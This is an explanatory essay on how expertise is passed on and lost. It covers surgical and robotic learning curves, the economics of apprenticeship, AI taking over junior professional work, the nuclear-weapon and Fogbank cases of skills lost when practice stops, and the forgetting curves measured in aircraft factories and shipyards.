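Dones and colleagues conclude that residents did not increase complications, but their study was too small to show this. Complications followed 25 per cent of the operations with residents and 10 per cent of those with the assistant. All seven bowel injuries, bladder injuries and switches to open surgery happened with residents. The study had 108 patients, and the researchers calculate that they would have needed 373 to detect a difference of the size they saw in complications other than urinary infections.

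Supervision probably explains why serious harm is so hard to detect, because the attending can take over when something goes wrong. It also limits how many people one expert can teach, since an attending can guide only one or two residents through an operation at a time. After residency, no attending has to be present, and this is when the nine or so extra recurrences in a new prostate surgeon's first 250 patients happen. The prices above don't include them.

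### Robots, simulators and video

Prostate surgeons who operate with a robot seem to have escaped the early part of the curve. The surgeon sits at a console and controls jointed instruments while looking at a magnified, three-dimensional picture. UroToday's *Better taught better learned*, an account by the researchers themselves, describes 8,101 of these operations by 46 surgeons at nine institutions. The risk of recurrence hardly changed with experience, and the relationship was not statistically significant:

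| Technique | After 10 operations | After 250 | After more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 17.9% | 10.7% | roughly level |
| Keyhole | 17% | 16% | 9% after 750 |
| Robot-assisted | 17.5% | 17.3% | 15.9% after 1,000 |

The researchers suggest that better training may be the reason. Robotic surgeons can practise on simulators, and many take a structured course where they must reach a set standard before moving on. They can also learn from video that shows exactly what the operating surgeon saw, whereas an open operation deep in the pelvis is hard to film. A good video could pass on some of the knowledge that Collins found people had to be shown, and any number of learners could watch it at once.

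Simulators may well have shortened the time it takes to learn to operate safely, but this is still only a hypothesis, and we cannot work out from the recurrence figures how much time they saved. The researchers did not report comparing surgeons who had trained on simulators with surgeons who had not, and the robot itself may make the operation easier to learn. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give similar beginners different training and then follow their patients.

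A flat curve can mean that beginners are already excellent or that practice does not improve the results, and the figures are compatible with either. The robotic surgeons' recurrence rate stayed close to that of open surgeons who were just starting. The studies used different patients and probably different definitions of recurrence, so this does not show that robotic surgery controls cancer less well.

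Surgeons who operate with robots still improve at other parts of the operation. Bravi, Tin and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Experience on the Risk of Surgical Margins*, studied nine surgeons in Milan and found that the share of patients with cancer at the edge of the removed tissue fell from 16.7 per cent after ten operations to 9.6 per cent after 250. Earlier experience of open surgery made no significant difference to this share.

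*The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology*, a review, cites one study in which the share of patients who regained bladder control rose from 60 per cent at first to 90 per cent after 400 operations. In another, results for sexual function kept improving until the surgeon had done 250 to 300 nerve-sparing operations. Simulators and video may have helped with the early cases, but robotic surgeons apparently still need to operate on hundreds of patients to learn how to remove the cancer without damaging the surrounding tissue.

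## Apprenticeship contracts and who pays for teaching

Surgical residency is a form of apprenticeship, in which a learner works beside an expert for months or years and provides labour in exchange for teaching. The residents' labour makes up for some of the time their teachers lose. Surgical residents in the United States typically work 80 hours a week, and *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017) cites research from 1992 that found they spent about 20 hours a week on menial work.

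This arrangement gives the expert a reason to teach slowly, because the payments stop once the learner knows enough to leave. Some of the time people spend learning a trade may therefore be due to the arrangement rather than the difficulty of the skill.

### The craft contract

European craft guilds, which were associations of the masters of a trade in a town, trained artisans through apprenticeship from about the twelfth century. Parents usually made the contract on their son's behalf, and many paid the master a fee at the start, which the English called a premium. The master agreed to teach the trade and often to house and feed the boy, who worked for him in return. In Adam Smith's day, the usual term was seven years, which Smith thought too long. He noted that families who could not pay the master committed the boy for extra years instead.

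Apprentices spent part of their term learning very little. A young woodcarver might sweep floors, run errands and light the stove for a year or two before anyone let him sharpen a tool. George Herbert, a shoemaker's apprentice, recalled working from three or four in the morning until ten at night for three weeks straight. His father threatened legal action, without effect. In Fudenberg and Rayo's account, the master had a stronger threat because he could stop teaching the boy.

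De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2018), in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, explain why apprenticeship contracts caused trouble. No contract could specify exactly what the master would teach, how well or how fast, and a boy who did not yet know the trade could hardly judge the teaching he was getting. A master could therefore take the boy's labour and teach him as little as possible. An apprentice could also cheat his master by leaving as soon as he became useful.

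Historians disagree about how much guilds helped apprenticeship. S. R. Epstein argued that guilds lasted for centuries largely because they made apprenticeship contracts work, by punishing masters who neglected their apprentices and stopping other masters from hiring runaways. Sheilagh Ogilvie replied that apprenticeship often worked without guilds, and that guilds mainly protected their members' incomes by keeping out women, Jews and other outsiders. Both could be right, since a guild with the power to enforce contracts can also use it to exclude competitors.

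### Whom an apprentice can learn from

De la Croix and colleagues built a model of economic growth around this problem. Before the Industrial Revolution, they argue, craftsmen's knowledge was almost entirely tacit, so it could spread only as far as masters were willing to teach. Teaching takes effort, and a master will make that effort for a stranger's child only if something holds him to the bargain. They compare four institutions:

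| Institution | What holds the master to the bargain | Who teaches the young | How far a good method spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Nothing beyond the household | Their own parents | It stays in one family |
| Clan | Trust and reputation among relatives | Parents, uncles and other kin | Through the clan |
| Guild | The masters of the trade acting together | Any master, but the guild may limit places | Through the whole trade |
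| Market | Courts or another public authority | Any master, with no limit on places | Through the whole trade, to more learners |

In the model, a young worker who learns from several masters adopts the best method he has seen. Simple arithmetic shows why it matters where those masters come from. If he learns from m masters picked at random from the trade, the best of them will on average rank

m / (m + 1)

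of the way from the worst to the best in the trade. One master puts him halfway up, and four put him 80 per cent of the way. But four uncles who all learned from the same grandfather know much the same things, so they may teach him little more than one uncle would.

De la Croix and colleagues think Western Europe pulled ahead of China, India and the Middle East before industrialisation because those regions relied on clans, while Europe moved from families to guilds and later to markets. European guilds also had journeymen, trained workers who gained experience under other masters and carried techniques with them. Clans worked better than isolated families, so regions with strong clans had less reason to make the effort to set up something new.

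The theory partly supports both Epstein and Ogilvie. Guilds in the model restrict places to raise prices, so they do worse than an open market, but they still spread knowledge further than clans. The best evidence for the theory is that European masters and apprentices were much less likely to be related than those elsewhere. This makes the theory plausible, but Europe differed from China in many other ways, and treating three large regions as one type of society is a drastic simplification.

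### Why an expert might teach slowly

De la Croix and colleagues worry mostly about masters who don't teach. The economist Gary Becker worried that if a firm teaches a worker skills that are useful anywhere, a rival can hire the worker away and the firm loses its investment. The worker could solve this by paying for the training, for example by accepting a lower wage. But many beginners have no savings, and a bank that lends them money cannot repossess a skill if they fail to repay.

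In *Relational knowledge transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2017) model how a profit-seeking expert would teach a novice who starts with no money and can leave at any time. They assume that the expert can pass on any amount of knowledge instantly and at no cost, so any slowness in the model must come from the incentives. The novice would leave without paying if taught everything on the first day, but needs some knowledge to produce anything. The expert therefore gives away some knowledge for free, takes what the novice produces with it, and hands over the rest gradually.

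The best speed follows from the novice's choice between staying and leaving. Let Y be what a fully trained worker produces in a year, y(t) what the novice can produce after t years, T the length of the training and r the yearly discount rate, which measures how much less people value money that comes later. During training, the expert keeps everything the novice produces. A novice who leaves after t years earns y(t) a year from then on, which is worth y(t)/r. One who stays earns nothing until year T and Y a year after that. The novice therefore stays only if

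y(t) ≤ Y e^(−r(T − t))

The expert wants the novice to produce as much as possible, so he teaches just enough to keep y(t) at this limit. The novice's output then grows at the rate r. Valued from the first day, each year's output is worth the same amount, Y e^(−rT), and over T years the expert collects

T × Y e^(−rT)

A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of payment but makes each year's payment smaller. The total is greatest when

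T = 1/r

and the novice's output on the first day is then Y/e, or about 37 per cent of full output. Garicano and Rayo call this the "1/e rule".

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, training lasts ten years. The novice produces 37 per cent of full output at the start, 61 per cent after five years and 100 per cent at the end. At 5 per cent, training lasts twenty years, because the novice will wait longer for the rest of the knowledge and the expert will wait longer for the payments.

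The novice eventually learns everything the expert knows, so the arrangement slows the transfer but doesn't make it less complete. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, teaching everything on the first day would create value equal to ten years of full output. Under the expert's preferred contract, the expert and the novice each get about 3.7 years' worth. The other 2.6 years' worth is lost because the novice spends ten years producing less than he could if he were fully taught.

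Very little of this delay is needed to compensate the expert for teaching. In the 2013 version of the paper, Garicano and Rayo also look for the shortest training that covers a fixed cost of teaching. If that cost equals a full year of a trained worker's output, the formula above shows that an apprenticeship of just over 13 months would cover it, and the rest of the ten years would be profit for the expert.

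### How much of the delay is deliberate

These numbers show what an expert would gain by teaching slowly, but they don't measure how often experts do it. Garicano and Rayo offer only anecdotal examples. They say consulting firms move junior staff between clients partly so that nobody becomes good enough at one kind of problem to set up alone, and that law firms train associates very slowly while they "pay their dues". Other explanations are possible. For example, a consultant who has seen many industries may be more useful. Many skills also take years to learn even when nobody is holding anything back. The prostate surgeons who needed about 250 operations to reach their best results had already finished their training.

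It is easier to test whether training speeds up when the expert has less to gain from delay. The model makes several predictions of this kind.

An expert with no competitors would take a modest premium, or upfront fee, and then teach at the same speed as before. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the premium would have to exceed about 3.7 years of full output before it shortened the training. When Garicano and Rayo let experts compete for novices, even a small payment buys faster teaching, though they show this only for training in at most two steps. Smith's remark that families without money gave extra years fits competing masters better than a master with no competitors. The difference competition makes also suggests that guilds could also do harm by stopping their masters from competing for apprentices, since training could then be slow even for boys whose parents had paid.

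Another prediction is that experts will teach more slowly if their pupils will later compete with them, and faster if trained pupils make the experts' own work more productive. The British laser laboratories roughly fit this prediction, since rival universities shared much less than the government laboratory that was well ahead of them.

Garicano and Rayo also argue that a legal limit on the length of an apprenticeship would make masters teach faster. Earlier economists, worried that trainees would leave too soon, had recommended longer apprenticeships with a subsidy for each one completed. Fudenberg and Rayo add long hours to the model, which let an expert collect payment faster by overworking the apprentice. Training takes less than 1/r years if the extra hours go into skilled work, but still takes the full 1/r if they go only into menial work. Limits on hours or length would help in only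 some of these cases.

Regulations in Germany and Switzerland set the length of apprenticeships, usually at three to four years. Economists comparing employer surveys in the two countries find that most Swiss firms recover the cost of an apprentice by the end of the training, while the average German firm does not. The main reason is that Swiss apprentices spend more of their time on productive work. They therefore come close to paying for their own teaching through their work, as in Garicano and Rayo's model.

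German employers are harder to explain with this model because many of them pay for skills that a rival could use. They can recover the money if the apprentice stays, which saves them the cost of finding and training someone else. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke have argued that firms will pay for general training when workers cannot easily change jobs, or when other employers cannot tell how good a worker is. Such employers probably have less incentive to delay teaching, since they want a fully skilled worker as soon as possible.

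### When AI does the junior work

A first-year associate at an American law firm may spend all day reviewing contracts, which the firm can bill to clients at $400 to $600 an hour. Garicano gives these figures in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* and argues that such work has long paid for the training of young professionals. AI can now do much of this work. Rayo told Kellogg Insight, in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

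In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) add AI to their model of apprenticeship. AI makes a novice's work worthless to the expert unless the novice can outperform it, but it may also make fully trained people more productive. Training is at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI if what they call the expertise leverage ratio is above e, about 2.72. This ratio is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

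The number e appears because of the 1/e rule. The expert's preferred contract starts the novice at 1/e of full output. If AI can do less than that, the expert can keep the same contract. If AI can do more, the novice has to start at a higher level, and there is less knowledge left to sell. Let R be the leverage ratio. When R is below e, the formula for the novice's output gives a training period of

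T = ln(R) / r

The table uses a discount rate of 10 per cent and holds a graduate's output fixed:

| Leverage ratio | Novice's starting output | Length of training | Expert's earnings, in years of a graduate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 10 years | 3.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 4.1 years | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 91% | 1 year | 0.9 |

At first, AI shortens training without costing the expert much. Novices benefit because they skip some of the years that the expert had added for profit. The expert's earnings fall sharply only when AI can do nearly everything a graduate can. If those earnings fall below the cost of teaching, the expert stops taking novices.

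That point would probably come much sooner than in the table. In the model, the expert can bring a novice to 67 per cent of full output on the first day at no cost. A real expert would need months or years to do that, and AI would be doing the work that used to pay for that training.

### Learning from a worse teacher

Apprenticeship could get worse even if every novice still found a job. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models an economy where people work one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. Experts differ in skill, and none can produce anything without several novices to do the routine tasks.

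Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and each working expert needs n novices. Only the best 1/n of experts can find enough novices to work. If n is 10, the top tenth of experts train the whole next generation. If machines take over half of the remaining routine tasks, n falls to 5 and the top fifth do the training. Everyone still has a job, and output rises at once because the machines are more productive and more experts can work. But half of the novices now learn from experts who would not have been good enough to teach before.

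The effect on growth depends on how rare outstanding experts are. Assume that the share of experts with more than a given skill q falls in proportion to q^(−α), a pattern in which a few people are far better than the rest. Keeping only the top 1/n then multiplies the skill of the next generation by

n^(1/α)

If α is 5, a value chosen only for illustration, skill grows by 58 per cent per generation when n is 10 and by 38 per cent when n is 5.

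Novices cannot prevent this by accepting lower wages, because many would already work unpaid for the best experts, and wages can't fall below zero. In Ide's model, automation can therefore leave present and future generations worse off overall, even though it raises output immediately.

Ide also describes how AI could have the opposite effect. If it saves experts enough supervision time, the best of them could take on more novices, and good methods would spread faster. Ide thinks the evidence so far fits the pessimistic case better, perhaps because the time savings are still small or because an expert can give attention to only a limited number of people.

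The cases in surgery and physics make it hard to accept the assumption that novices copy their mentors exactly. Ide relaxes it in extensions of the model, along with the assumption that people learn only from their mentor. The claim that it matters whom a beginner works beside has better support. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) that draws on office closures and later return-to-office rules at a large American company. Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other firms were also more likely to hire them away, which is what Becker said would discourage an employer from training them.

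### Entry-level hiring in 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing junior jobs comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data up to September 2025 to compare workers in occupations that AI affects a lot with those in other occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the affected occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to the others, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms, while employment among experienced workers stayed stable.

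The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with data up to June 2026, put the gap for young workers at 19 per cent. Most of it came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from people leaving or losing their jobs. Employment fell mainly where people mostly use AI to replace human tasks, and was level or rising where AI mostly helps workers with their tasks. We would expect this if AI were taking over the work that juniors do in exchange for training.

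Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these figures descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They found no sign of widespread job losses.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in a government survey and did not find it. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work. The group's unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted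 a job but were not actively searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

Both sets of results may be correct. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a different kind of job is missing from the programmers in the payroll data but doesn't count as unemployed. Programming has still lost someone who could have learned its expertise, even if the labour market as a whole looks healthy.

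Neither study tests Ide's theory, because the theory is about who trains young workers. Unemployment could stay low even if many of them moved from the best firms to weaker ones. Ide mentions anecdotal reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. To test the theory, researchers would need to track which employers and mentors individual graduates work with and how skilled they become. The most useful part of that evidence will take years to collect.

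### Other ways to pay

If junior work no longer pays for training, someone else has to. Rayo suggests that apprentices could agree to accept lower pay for some time after they finish, or that governments could offer grants and loans. The first idea runs into Becker's problem again, because a trained worker can leave unless the agreement is enforceable. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs to firms that provide certified training, and suggests that competing firms could share the cost of a common programme. Both also want universities to prepare students to be more useful than AI alone as soon as they start work. That would move part of the teaching cost from employers to students and taxpayers.

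Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that the matter is urgent because today's gains from AI depend on experts who developed their judgement before it existed. Once they retire, a firm that stopped training juniors may find nobody to replace them. But each firm can hope to hire experts its competitors trained, so even firms that accept this argument may not train juniors themselves.

Some employers have started to plan how they train juniors. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) draws on accounts from junior and senior software engineers. In it, one senior engineer describes giving juniors gradually larger tasks and having them define the problem themselves and work out which senior colleagues to consult. This may well teach them more than the routine work that AI has taken over, but it also takes up senior engineers' time, and the juniors' work may no longer cover the cost.

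## Skills lost when practice stops

A firm that has stopped training juniors may still be able to hire experts from its competitors. But when a government cancels a programme or customers stop buying, a whole trade can stop practising its skills. Anyone who tries to revive them later may have nobody left to ask and have to work from documents and whatever the experts made.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

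In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that some of the knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons could be lost, although many people say the weapons cannot be uninvented. In their paper, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they accepted that the physics would stay in print, but they thought that designing and building a weapon also takes skills that people learn from one another at work. If nobody used those skills for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skills might vanish. People could make the weapons again, but they would in a sense have to reinvent them.

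The skill of making stone tools died out in industrial societies. Some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered it by trial and error, but it is hard to know whether they work as Stone Age people did or have found their own method.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's first evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join it, because he thought a bomb would be easy to put together once others had produced the nuclear material. The first staffing plan, in 1942, called for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists understood the nuclear physics fairly well, but they badly underestimated the engineering.

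MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, without asking about anything secret. By the late 1980s these laboratories had the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines, but designers said they still relied on judgement built up over years of comparing calculations with test results. A new designer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Younger designers learned by working with older ones, who also reviewed their proposals. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

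One interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the United States at the time, and at most eighty at the peak in the mid-1970s. A skill that so few people have could disappear when one generation retires.

Some nuclear weapons designers had already worked through a halt in testing, a voluntary moratorium that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Some senior staff left during it, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. One interviewee recalled that young people "really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, the designers found that they had seriously underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. So a group that stops practising may lose its sense of how far to trust its own documents, and may not notice the loss.

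### Countries that repeated one another's work

The third body of evidence is the history of other countries' programmes. If a good description were enough, a country that had one should have finished much faster than the Americans. MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for each programme:

| Country | Work began | First test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
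| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description from a spy at Los Alamos |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known attempt to copy a design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and industrial help, but not the prototype it was promised |

The Soviet team decided to copy the American bomb because that seemed safer than using its own design. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and had to justify the number, but he eventually needed many times that many. He later said that his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the Americans' calculations and experiments.

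Britain had a better start, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could state the principles clearly and list the parts, but often didn't know how the Americans had made those parts. In 1944, planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By 1952 it had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The British also changed the design twice, so they didn't end up with the copy they had wanted.

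Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China but still took several years to master part of it. An American official said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed for its nuclear weapons programme from Western companies and thoroughly searched the published literature. After about fifteen years, it had still not built a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme. Inspectors attributed much of the failure to a shortage of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed an important reactor in 1981.

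### How strong the argument is

In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi called the belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented "largely wrong". They were more cautious in their academic paper, where they admitted that no single piece of their evidence was compelling and raised most of the objections themselves.

The dates in the table cannot measure how hard it was to learn to design a weapon. Each country also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, which usually cost far more and needed far more people than the design work. The countries also differed in wealth and urgency. In Britain, organisations that wanted skilled staff for other work were slow to release them to the bomb project.

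The first nuclear tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the missing skills were so hard to acquire. The worst early failures happened at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written. Livermore's first three tests, in 1953 and 1954, were all disappointing. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new in the first two, so those two are weak evidence of whether its staff could have followed the documents.

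The interviewees also had a reason to stress judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that computers cannot replace experience is a good argument against one. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, denied the importance of judgement. This partly answers the objection, but the designers worked on sophisticated weapons, and an older or simpler type may need less judgement.

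Three further points limit what a long halt could achieve. Everyone now knows that the weapons work, so a later team would keep going after early failures, as the Glasgow physicists did. The civil nuclear industry and other branches of engineering would keep some of the skills alive. And MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a group content with a crude weapon might manage without much of the skill. They conclude that the need for tacit knowledge slows rearmament, perhaps enough for others to notice in time. They also want nuclear materials to be controlled and governments to no longer see a reason to have the weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) similarly treats lost skill as one part of dismantling a whole weapons complex.

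A more basic problem with the argument is that the Soviet Union, Britain and the others had never had the skill. Their histories show how hard it is to acquire from a distance, but not how much an organisation forgets after a pause, when it still has its records, old products and perhaps a few retired staff. To find that out, we need a case where the same organisation stopped and started again.

### Relearning to make Fogbank

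Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped, and then dismantled the factory. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76, which is carried by submarines. The programme required new Fogbank.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by US congressional auditors, says that the National Nuclear Security Administration had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with expertise had retired or left. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, according to a Los Alamos article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

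The agency knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the biggest risks to the programme, and it had a sensible plan. It would build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the meantime at an existing small pilot plant, and consider developing a substitute. It carried out all three parts badly. The factory opened about a year late, after disputes over safety rules. The pilot plant lost its funding for a time. The agency dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

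In March 2007 the final batches from the new factory turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" did not solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO breaks down the extra cost:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |
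| Total | $69 million |

This is a little over 2 per cent of what the agency then expected the whole W76 programme to cost. Part of the $24 million went on keeping up the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble while another group relearned its work.

The agency rejected the auditors' account. In a list of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied forgetting the recipe. It said it had faced the usual difficulties of starting up a complex process, made worse by the retirement of experienced staff. By then it had been making the material successfully since the spring of 2008, and it described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old.

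The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an outside group that favours arms reductions, argued that poor planning had caused at least as much of the trouble as the lack of trained people. Both sides had political reasons for their views, as supporters of new warheads and factories were using Fogbank as evidence that the old arsenal could not be maintained. GAO's findings give the Center's argument considerable support, since the factory's late opening matches the delay in the warheads almost exactly. But the late opening did so much damage only because it took away a year that staff needed to relearn the process.

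### The step nobody knew about

Staff had followed the historical process but were getting bad batches. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, they eventually found that the original material had contained a necessary impurity that the new batches lacked. Modern cleaning of the ingredients had removed the source of the impurity. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also presents the impurity as the main point of the Los Alamos article on the discovery, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*.

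The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s apparently never knew that the impurity mattered. Collins calls this unrecognised knowledge, and Stradivari's varnish is another example. Fuller records might not have helped, because nobody would have thought to include the impurity in the recipe. The retired experts could not have explained its role either, though they might have noticed sooner that something was different.

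The Fogbank case only partly supports the idea that skills are lost with the people who hold them. The old staff had never known some of what was missing, because the process had relied on ordinary ingredients that stayed the same while the factory was running. If production had continued, the change in cleaning would probably have spoiled a batch while the old staff were still there to compare it with recent good ones. After a long pause, whoever restarts the process has to deal with many such changes at once.

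Once staff understood the impurity, they could write it down and control it. The relearned process was better documented than the original in this respect, which may be why the agency thought the new material could be better than the old.

### What good records can do

Los Alamos has had better records for another task, relearning how to make the plutonium cores of warheads. A factory at Rocky Flats in Colorado made thousands of these cores, and its staff documented every process in detail. After the factory closed, Los Alamos received boxes of its papers and digitised them.

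In a magazine article, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that these records now help it make better-informed decisions. Robert Webster, a deputy director, compared the laboratory to the monasteries that preserved knowledge in the Dark Ages, in remarks quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, which monitors the laboratory. Bob Putnam, who once ran the manufacturing programme, was less comfortable with the task. He said it was like "being asked to recreate the Sistine Chapel from da Vinci's drawings". (Michelangelo painted the ceiling, so the comparison may be even gloomier than he intended.)

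Both men could be right. The archive is worth having, and the Fogbank staff would have welcomed one like it. But a laboratory that wants to show it can do the job has a reason to praise its archive, and neither remark shows how much time the records saved. Measuring that would require comparing two similar processes that stopped for equally long, one with good records and one without.

### A learning curve with forgetting

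Economists have better numbers for ordinary factories, which slow down and speed up much more often than governments abandon a weapon. They start from the learning curve. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft took less labour to build as a factory built more of them. The usual formula for the labour L that goes into one unit is

L = A × E^(−b)

where A is a constant, E is the factory's experience and b sets how fast it learns. In Wright's version, experience is simply the number of units built so far. If b is 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts labour by 20 per cent, which is the classic figure for aircraft.

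This version treats a plane from twenty years ago as worth just as much practice as one from last month. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple let experience fade instead. If a share d of it disappears each month and the factory builds q units in that month, then

E next month = (1 − d) × E + q

When production stops, q is zero and experience only shrinks. After m idle months, the labour needed for the next unit has risen by a factor of

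(1 − d)^(−b × m)

At a loss of 4 per cent a month, a year's halt leaves 0.96¹², or about 61 per cent, of the experience. With b at 0.32, the next unit then takes about 17 per cent more labour than it would have before the halt (0.61^(−0.32) ≈ 1.17).

The formula also implies that a factory can lose more experience by running slowly for years than by closing for a single year. At a steady pace, experience rises only until each month's forgetting cancels out that month's practice, which happens when E equals q/d. If d is 4 per cent, experience levels off at 25 months' worth of output, however long the factory has been running. If such a factory closes for a year and then returns to its old pace, it needs about 17 months to regain half of the experience it lost. If it instead stays open but permanently halves its output, its experience eventually halves too, and labour per unit settles about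 25 per cent higher.

### Lockheed's TriStar

In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard tested the formula on the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built in California between 1970 and 1984. Military planes are usually built at a steady rate, which makes forgetting hard to detect. A factory that learns at 25 per cent per doubling and forgets 5 per cent may look the same as one that learns at 20 per cent and forgets nothing. The two were easier to tell apart with the TriStar because it sold so unevenly. Lockheed made as few as four in one year and as many as 42 in another, and it recorded the labour hours for each plane.

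At first Lockheed's factory followed an ordinary learning curve. The 112th plane took about 226,000 hours of labor, a sixth as many as the first. Then orders fell, Lockheed cut production, and the hours per plane began to rise. They kept rising after production picked up again, with a second peak at the 181st plane in March 1980. A learning curve without forgetting cannot explain this rise, because experience in such a model never decreases.

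Benkard estimated that the factory lost between 4 and 5 per cent of its experience each month. Adding this loss rate to the formula explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the plain learning curve could not. Benkard also checked for other causes. A strike at the end of 1977 had little effect on deliveries. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when it was high.

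Part of the increase came from the switch to a new, shorter version of the TriStar. Benkard estimates that only about 70 per cent of the factory's experience with the old model carried over, so the first new plane took about 25 per cent more labour than another of the old model would have, even though the same people built it on the same production line.

The TriStar factory also learned faster than the classic curve, with an exponent b of about 0.63. If it lost 4 per cent of its experience each month, a year's halt would therefore raise labour per plane by about 36 per cent, compared with 17 per cent on the classic curve.

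Benkard points out that the word "forgetting" is slightly misleading here, because individual workers may not have forgotten anything. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not rehire the same people later. Its union agreement also let senior workers move into other jobs, and one vacancy could lead to as many as ten moves. Each worker who moved had to learn a new task, even if they had been very good at the old one. The data contain only hours per plane, so they cannot separate the effects of these layoffs and moves from those of workers getting rusty at a job they might do only once every few weeks.

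### How much did the shipyards forget?

Other estimates vary widely, even for the same shipyards. Argote and her colleagues concluded that the American yards that built Liberty ships, cargo vessels mass-produced during the Second World War, lost most of their experience within a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records in the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero".

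kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a summary that puts the earlier estimates at 15 to 25 per cent a month and Thompson's at 3 to 6 per cent. That range is not zero, and it would place the shipyards close to the TriStar factory. Thompson tried several forms of the learning curve, so they may have given different answers. The table applies each rate to a year's halt, with b at 0.32 throughout:

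| Experience lost per month | Source of the rate | Experience left after a year | Extra labour per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Thompson's lowest estimate | 100% | none |
| 3% to 6% | Thompson, as kingcnut quotes it | 69% to 48% | 12% to 27% |
| 4% | Benkard | 61% | 17% |
| 15% to 25% | Argote and colleagues, as kingcnut quotes it | 14% to 3% | 87% to 202% |

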